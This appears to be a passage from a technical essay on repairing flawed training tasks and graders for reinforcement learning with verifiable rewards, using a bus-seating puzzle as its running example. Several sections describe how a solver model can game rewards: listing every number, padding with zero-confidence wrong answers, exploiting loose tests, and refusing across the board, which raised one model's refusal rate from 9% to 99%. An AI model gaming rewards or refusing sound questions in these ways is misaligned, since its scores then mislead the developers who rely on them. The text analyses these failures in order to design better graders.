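One of the printed examples seems to include a distractor that also works. The program has to store a five-by-five table of integers, and the missing line reserves memory for each row. The original line reserves room for five integers, while this distractor reserves room for five memory addresses. On most current computers an address takes up more room than an integer, so the program would waste memory but still work, and a solver that chose the distractor would get no credit.

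Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, measured how often a distractor restates the correct answer. They had a model write new distractors for 5,000 medical questions over seven rounds. For 222 questions (4.4%), at least one proposed distractor meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A check for equivalent meaning caught these cases. But when 12 and 13 are both correct answers, the check wouldn't catch 13 as a distractor for 12, because the two numbers don't mean the same thing.

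Their method might favour such distractors, because it keeps the options that draw the most responses marked wrong. If the options included both 12 and 13, a careful solver might choose 13 half the time, and the method would rate 13 a strong distractor. Checking every option with a forward program, where one exists, would avoid this.

Good distractors make guessing less likely to succeed. Guo and colleagues found that improving the distractors lowered the share of responses with a correct answer but faulty reasoning from 26% to 11%. Training on the improved questions raised one model's average on five medical benchmarks from 40.9% to 42.6%, and another's from 49.5% to 51.9%.

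### Replacing the recorded answer with a test

The developer can also leave the bus question unchanged and replace the grader. A short program can accept any whole number of seats s that satisfies both 4s ≥ 47 and 3s < 47, so that all four valid answers earn the reward. Absolute Zero uses this kind of test when it runs a proposed input through the original program.

In ReSyn, He and colleagues have a language model write the tests. Starting from about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes Python programs that generate puzzles, word them as questions and test proposed answers. After filtering, 418 of these programs remained, and the researchers used them to make 16,000 training puzzles. Training on the puzzles raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its score on GSM8K rose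 from 82.3% to 91.4%.

He and colleagues also compared three ways of grading:

| Grader | Score on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|
| A program tests the answer | 75.2% |
| The answer must match one calculated by a program | 74.9% |
| The answer must match one worked out by a language model | 68.8% |

The first two scores are too close to distinguish. Using a program helped, but this comparison gives little evidence that accepting several answers did. Many of the puzzles may have had only one answer. In the researchers' printed example, the solver has to find the lowest cost of crossing a grid. Two routes can tie for the lowest cost, but the answer is still a single number, so grading by matching that number is fair. A developer can also repair a task this way, by asking for something that doesn't depend on which solution the solver finds. For the buses, the question could be how many different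 seat numbers would work, and the answer is 4.

The variety of generators mattered more. With the total held at about 16,000 puzzles, training on 400 generators gave a score of 75.2%, compared with 69.9% for 100 generators and 71.2% for 25.

A model-written test can be wrong, so ReSyn has a language model review the code and then check sample questions for missing information and loopholes. If a generator fails, the model revises it, and the system discards it if it fails again. The model also attempts the puzzles, and the system keeps a generator only if success falls significantly as the puzzles get harder. This removes tests that accept or reject almost everything. During training, a test that crashes gives a score of 0, and the algorithm ignores questions on which every attempt gets the same score.

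These safeguards don't measure how often the tests are right. A test that accepted only one of several valid answers could go undetected, since larger puzzles may have more alternatives and so would look harder. A test that is too loose can do more damage. If the program for the buses checked only that 4s ≥ 47, a solver could earn the reward by always answering 1,000. The developer can catch such faults by running the test on the planted 12, which should pass, and on 11, 16 and 1,000, which should all fail.

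### Asking for every answer

If the question asks for every possible number of seats, the correct answer is 12, 13, 14 and 15. This teaches the solver to keep looking after the first answer and to work out when it has found them all. The grader needs the complete list, which a developer already has if they have tried every allowed number.

How the solver can cheat depends on the reward. Puri and colleagues ask for a fixed number of different answers and count how many are correct. If three answers were required, any three of the four bus sizes would get the maximum reward, so the solver would have no reason to find the fourth. If five were required, it would have to add a wrong number, which carries no penalty. If the solver could choose the length of its list, it could write every number from 1 to 100 and be sure to include all four.

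A score that penalizes missing and extra answers avoids this. One common choice, called F1, is

2 × (correct answers given) / (answers given + answers in the full set).

The complete list earns 8/8 = 1, the single answer 12 earns 2/5 = 0.4, and the list from 1 to 100 earns 8/104, or about 0.08. The score still rewards some hedging when the solver is unsure, as Zhang and colleagues showed in their search experiments.

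Under Puri and colleagues' second reward, the solver also gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. Each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the reward subtracts the average squared difference between confidence and score. A solver that has to fill a fifth place can then write 16, a wrong answer, with a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while a confidence of 1 would lower its reward by 0.2.

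For longer answers, the developer also has to decide what counts as different. Puri and colleagues give three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits, as an example of varied solutions. The first and third both turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, but arrange the steps differently. The second uses another method but gives the wrong result for 0 and 5, because it counts no digits in 0.

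### Making "not determined" the correct answer

The developer can also keep the original bus question and record "not determined" as its answer. This teaches the solver to check whether a question has a unique answer before giving one. Training on ordinary RLVR tasks tends to weaken that habit.

In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, "I don't know" earned 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a share p of the questions is unanswerable and the solver can't tell which ones. If it solves answerable questions with probability q, then

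- always refusing earns p on average
- always answering earns (1 − p)·q.

With p = 10%, refusing scores higher when q is below 1/9, or about 11%. The solver therefore gains by refusing the hardest questions, even if they are sound. With p = 50%, refusing scores higher unless the solver never makes a mistake.

The results fit this calculation. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, one model's accuracy on a small set of competition problems fell from 55% to 47%. A 50% share could also lower accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. With 10% of the data replaced, the smallest model's refusal rate on altered problems rose only from 0% to 1%, probably because it almost never tried refusing and so was almost never rewarded for it. Its accuracy on the competition problems still fell by 10 points.

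Another model's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%. That test contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

Requiring a reason for each refusal would make blanket refusal harder. On the bus question, the solver could reply that 12 and 13 both fit, and a forward check on each number would prove that the answer isn't unique. On a sound question, no second answer exists, so the solver couldn't earn a reward this way. A question with no solution needs a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that no whole number of seats leads to exactly 9 buses. The grader should treat "several answers fit", "no answer fits" and "I can't solve this" as three different replies.

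### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on the defect and on whether a program can test an answer:

| Defect | Example | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| A few valid answers | 12 to 15 seats per bus | State a condition, accept any valid answer, or ask for all of them |
| Too many answers to list | How many sweets leave 2 over when 8 children share them? | Test each proposed answer with a program |
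| The hidden number has no effect | Friday's hours in Dana's weekend pay | Hide another number, or reward "not determined" |
| No valid answer | 47 children *fill* 4 buses | Correct the wording, or reward a proof that no answer exists |
| Rounding allows a range | Savings grow to "about 1,300 euros" | State the exact balance, or accept every rate that fits |
| Two possible readings | Simple or compound interest | Reword the question |
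| No program can test the answer | A missing step in a written proof | Offer options and check every distractor |

A repaired task needs to go through the validity checks again. The model that adds "smallest" to the bus question might also change "need" to "fill" and leave the question with no answer. Discarding a task makes sense when repairing and rechecking it would take more work than writing another, as long as the developer replaces it with one of the same kind. Otherwise, tasks that involve rounding and remainders will still disappear from the training data.
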